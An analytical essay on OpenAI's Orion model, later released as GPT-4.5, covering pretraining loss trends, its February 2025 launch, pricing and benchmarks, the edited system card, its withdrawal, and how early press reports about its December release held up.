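For a while OpenAI seemed to act as though its critics were right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. It explained that OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by spending more on post-training, and was in a hurry to release something. On this view, OpenAI chose post-training because it was a cheaper way to get better results soon, not because pre-training had stopped producing gains.

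Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that releasing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's private codebase. In 2025, the engineers had called this codebase their best test because they could be sure that no model had seen it in training.

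*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% in the second.

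So there was a real slowdown, or at least a long stretch of slow progress, and Orion came in the middle of it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as GPT-5.5, from 2026.

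This is good evidence for Chen's view. Measured by loss, Orion was a success, and OpenAI took about a year to match it. But the same evidence shows that loss can be a poor measure of what users notice. Orion was better than GPT-4 at predicting OpenAI's code, yet employees who tested it could not say that it was reliably better at coding.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the company admits to using only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for this, the losses before and after are not strictly comparable, because the average loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. That could distort the flat part of the curve, the part relevant to Orion.

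People also disagree about what happened in 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and was now catching up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter's explanation fits the timing of METR's break well. If it is correct, the slow period that began before Orion was mostly OpenAI's own problem, and the low slope for 2022 to 2025 was not a good measure of what pre-training could achieve.

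Better data may also have helped. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the results of training small models on each combination of the public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, so the ratio could be quite different for a model like Orion. But the result supports the engineers' view that data had become the priority.

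The claim that pre-training had hit a permanent wall in 2024 no longer looks tenable. Anthropic's loss has kept falling too, according to a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, who measured the scaling laws in 2020. But neither company's chart tests those laws directly, because both plot loss against time, while a scaling law relates loss to computing power. Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as proof that pre-training never plateaued, but would still like to see loss plotted against training compute.

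## What shipped, and which claims held up

### December without Orion

OpenAI's "12 Days of OpenAI" was a series of livestreams, one each weekday from 5 to 20 December 2024. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Recap*, the first day brought ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription that included o1. Sora, a video generator, followed on the third day. OpenAI's list of highlights also includes a phone number for ChatGPT and video in its voice mode. On the last day, OpenAI previewed o3, its next reasoning model after o1, and offered safety researchers early access. It did not release Orion under any name, so the spokesperson's October statement was accurate about both Orion and the "other great technology".

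Fifteen minutes before the final livestream, some people still expected the model. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Live blog* (2024) that the main rumours were o3 and GPT-4.5. A more concrete hint came from ChatGPT's code, where the developer Tibor Blaho found references to a "limited preview" of GPT-4.5 some time after Altman's denial. The Decoder inferred in *Code discovery suggests a GPT 4.5 preview is coming to ChatGPT Teams* that OpenAI would offer it to subscribers on the Team plan. Blaho had found real features this way before, but some took months to launch.

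### The February launch

On 12 February 2025, Altman posted a roadmap on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally". GPT-5 would follow, combining the GPT models and the o-series reasoning models in one system. That system would include o3, and OpenAI would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would be released, Altman answered "weeks / months".

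OpenAI released GPT-4.5 fifteen days later, on 27 February 2025, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and developers on any paid tier of the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it a research preview, the company's label for an early release meant to show how people use a model and where it fails. Plus and Team subscribers were due to get access the following week, and Enterprise and Edu customers the week after that. Quartz reported that Altman wrote he had wanted to launch to Plus and Pro together, but OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. All Plus users had access by 5 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025).

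Microsoft offered GPT-4.5 to businesses on Azure from the day of the launch, according to its *Announcing new models, customization tools, and enterprise agent upgrades*.

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Fidelity's *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* put GPT-4o's price at $2.50 per million input tokens, and Kahn put the overall difference at 15 to 30 times. A company that used GPT-4.5 to summarize a 10,000-token document in 500 tokens would have paid about 83 cents, against 3 cents with GPT-4o. Developers had little reason to build a product on GPT-4.5, because OpenAI told them on the first day that the model was "not a replacement for GPT-4o" and that it might not keep offering it in the API.

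OpenAI published these scores with the launch. The o3-mini column is for the model's "high" setting, which lets it reason for longer.

| Test | Subject | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
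| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | Knowledge tested in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA | Short, hard factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, including both coding tests. The summer before, OpenAI's testers had doubted that Orion was reliably better at coding. The biggest gain over GPT-4o was in mathematics, but o3-mini, which had learned to work through problems, still scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 there. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on factual questions because it had learned many more facts in its larger pre-training.

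Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and OpenAI's staff preferred to talk about how it felt to use. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that people chose it over GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday questions and almost 70% for knowledge work. OpenAI's published figures were lower, at 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% for three kinds of request. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, found everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. Gary Marcus called the model "a nothing burger". In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison reported waiting 112 seconds for it to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

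### "Not a frontier model"

GPT-4.5's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and limits, leaked before the announcement. It stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's research agent, on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The Verge put the first statement in its headline, *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, warns it’s not a frontier AI model*.

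OpenAI published the card with the line in it, then removed the line within hours. TechCrunch noted the change at 2:40 p.m. Pacific, in an update preserved in Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* now calls the model the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models.

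Kahn could find no reason for the deletion. The line made sense in a safety document, where it meant that GPT-4.5 could do little harm that OpenAI's reasoning models could not already do. But customers looking at a price of $75 per million tokens must have read it as an admission that the model was second-rate. It also clashed with the launch post, where OpenAI placed GPT-4.5 "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning". If Orion was the "next frontier model" that OpenAI said in May 2024 it was training, the line clashed with that announcement too. OpenAI probably cut the line because it was awkward, since the test results behind it had not changed in an afternoon.

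### Withdrawal and GPT-5

On 14 April 2025, 46 days after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the model from the API, and it shut off access on 14 July. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives both dates and recommends GPT-4.1, a newer model, as the replacement. Under the company's current rules, a preview model may get as little as two weeks' notice, so three months was fairly generous. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that some developers were upset anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model would stay in ChatGPT.

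OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date in the model's API identifier. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that it was starting to offer GPT-5 in Copilot. Users complained in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-4.5 had disappeared from ChatGPT too. If it had, it later returned, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that paying users could select it in their settings in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 27 June. OpenAI had already retired the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT that February, so Orion outlasted its successor there.

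### The claims against the record

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The Verge:** Orion exists, and people at OpenAI see it as GPT-4's successor | Altman identified it as GPT-4.5; later reporting agrees about its role | Right |
| Training finished in September 2024 | Bloomberg reported that an initial round ended that month | Right about that round; post-training continued |
| OpenAI plans to launch it by December | It launched on 27 February 2025 | Wrong as a forecast; unproven as a report of a plan |
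| Partner companies get it first, with no wide ChatGPT release at the start | Pro subscribers and paying API developers got it on the same day | Wrong about the actual launch, though ChatGPT access was narrow at first |
| Microsoft is preparing to host it on Azure as early as November | Azure had it on launch day | Plausible; the November date is unconfirmed |
| It is potentially up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4 | Chen described one order of magnitude, or about ten times | Not borne out |
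| **OpenAI:** no plans to release Orion in 2024 | No release that year | Right about the outcome; the plans are unverified |
| "Fake news" | The model was real and several details were right | Wrong about the article as a whole; perhaps fair about the date |
| "Random fantasy" | Same evidence | Unsupported |

The December date failed as a forecast. But the reporters wrote that OpenAI *planned* a December launch, which was true if OpenAI had that plan when The Verge published the report, even if it later changed the plan. If OpenAI never had such a plan, the claim was false, and a December launch would not have made it true.

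Same-day access on Azure is weaker evidence for The Verge's report than it looks. Microsoft must have prepared its servers before 27 February, but it could have done most of the work in January.

### Was Orion meant to be GPT-5?

The Verge was right to call Orion GPT-4's successor, whatever OpenAI intended to name it, but the intended name matters for judging how far the project fell short. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5. The Wall Street Journal also treated Orion and GPT-5 as one project in December 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. The Information later reported that OpenAI had built Orion to succeed GPT-4o directly and called it GPT-4.5 when the gains disappointed. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarised that report, which attributed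 the disappointing gains to a shortage of good web data and to changes to pre-training that worked in small models but failed in larger ones.

Chen gave Kantrowitz a simpler explanation. OpenAI tries to keep its names in line with past trends, he said, and the new model matched what a 4.5 should be, "and so we want to name it what it is".

OpenAI's numbering supports him. A tenfold increase in computing power raises the version number by half, so the label can be explained without a failed GPT-5. But OpenAI may have aimed for a much larger increase and stopped at tenfold. Faults and makeshift repairs pile up on a long training run until starting again makes more sense than carrying on, so a more ambitious project could have ended with only a half-number increase. OpenAI may also have had less computing power than it had hoped for, which would explain why its flagship didn't get more. Altman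 complained about the shortage in October 2024 and again on launch day.

OpenAI probably did set out to build GPT-5. The former employees, the Journal and The Information all suggest that it did, although no public document confirms it. Chen was explaining how OpenAI labels a finished model, which is compatible with the company having hoped for a bigger one.

### How plans fared the following spring

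In February 2025, The Verge and Altman both made new predictions about OpenAI's releases that are easier to check than the one from October.

| Prediction, February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Verge: GPT-4.5 by the end of the month | Released on 27 February |
| The Verge: GPT-5 as soon as late May | Released on 7 August, about ten weeks later |
| Altman: no standalone o3 | OpenAI released it in April |

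The Verge had published its two forecasts in its newsletter Notepad the week before the launch. Its launch report reminded readers of them but left out the December date. The first forecast was good, although Altman had already narrowed the timing by saying "weeks". The second gave only an earliest date, so the August release didn't strictly contradict it.

Altman's own roadmap is the most useful comparison. On 4 April, 51 days after ruling out a separate o3, he posted "change of plans: we are going to release o3 and o4-mini after all" (Willison, 2025). GPT-5 would now take "a few months". He said that combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected and that OpenAI now thought it could make GPT-5 much better than planned, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*. The date in o3's identifier is 16 April.

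Altman's February roadmap described a real plan, so it would be unreasonable to call it fake even though the company dropped the plan within two months. A reporter who had obtained that plan from a source and published it in February would have looked just as wrong by mid-April.

### Three explanations for the December date

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a December target and missed it. The model was later than Microsoft had expected, it had finished a round of training in September, and Bloomberg's source said in November that it still wasn't good enough to release. The Verge's source on partner access was also familiar with "the plan", which suggests a plan existed. If so, OpenAI must have dropped the target by about 25 October, when the spokesperson denied having one. That leaves little time between The Verge's reporting and the denial, unless its sources had seen an older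 schedule.

Another possibility is that the sources heard about something smaller than a launch. OpenAI might have set a tentative date that nobody had approved, or arranged for a few companies to test Orion before the new year, and a source might have described this as a launch. A partner test would explain why the servers had to be ready in November and why The Verge expected companies to get the model first, which isn't what happened in February. An account from even one partner that used Orion that winter would make this explanation much more convincing.

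Another possibility is that OpenAI was ready to release GPT-4.5 in December, shelved it, and changed its mind in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with its R1 reasoning model. Blaho's discovery and the rumours before the last livestream are consistent with this, but equally consistent with an ordinary delay, because code for a product often appears months before the product. This explanation also conflicts with the spokesperson's October denial of a December plan, unless OpenAI made the plan afterwards. And GPT-4.5 would have been an odd response to R1, which early users found better at mathematics, coding and logic.

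A missed target explains the most with the fewest extra assumptions. A misunderstood partner test is almost as good an explanation and, unlike a missed target, it accounts for The Verge's mistake about who would get Orion first.
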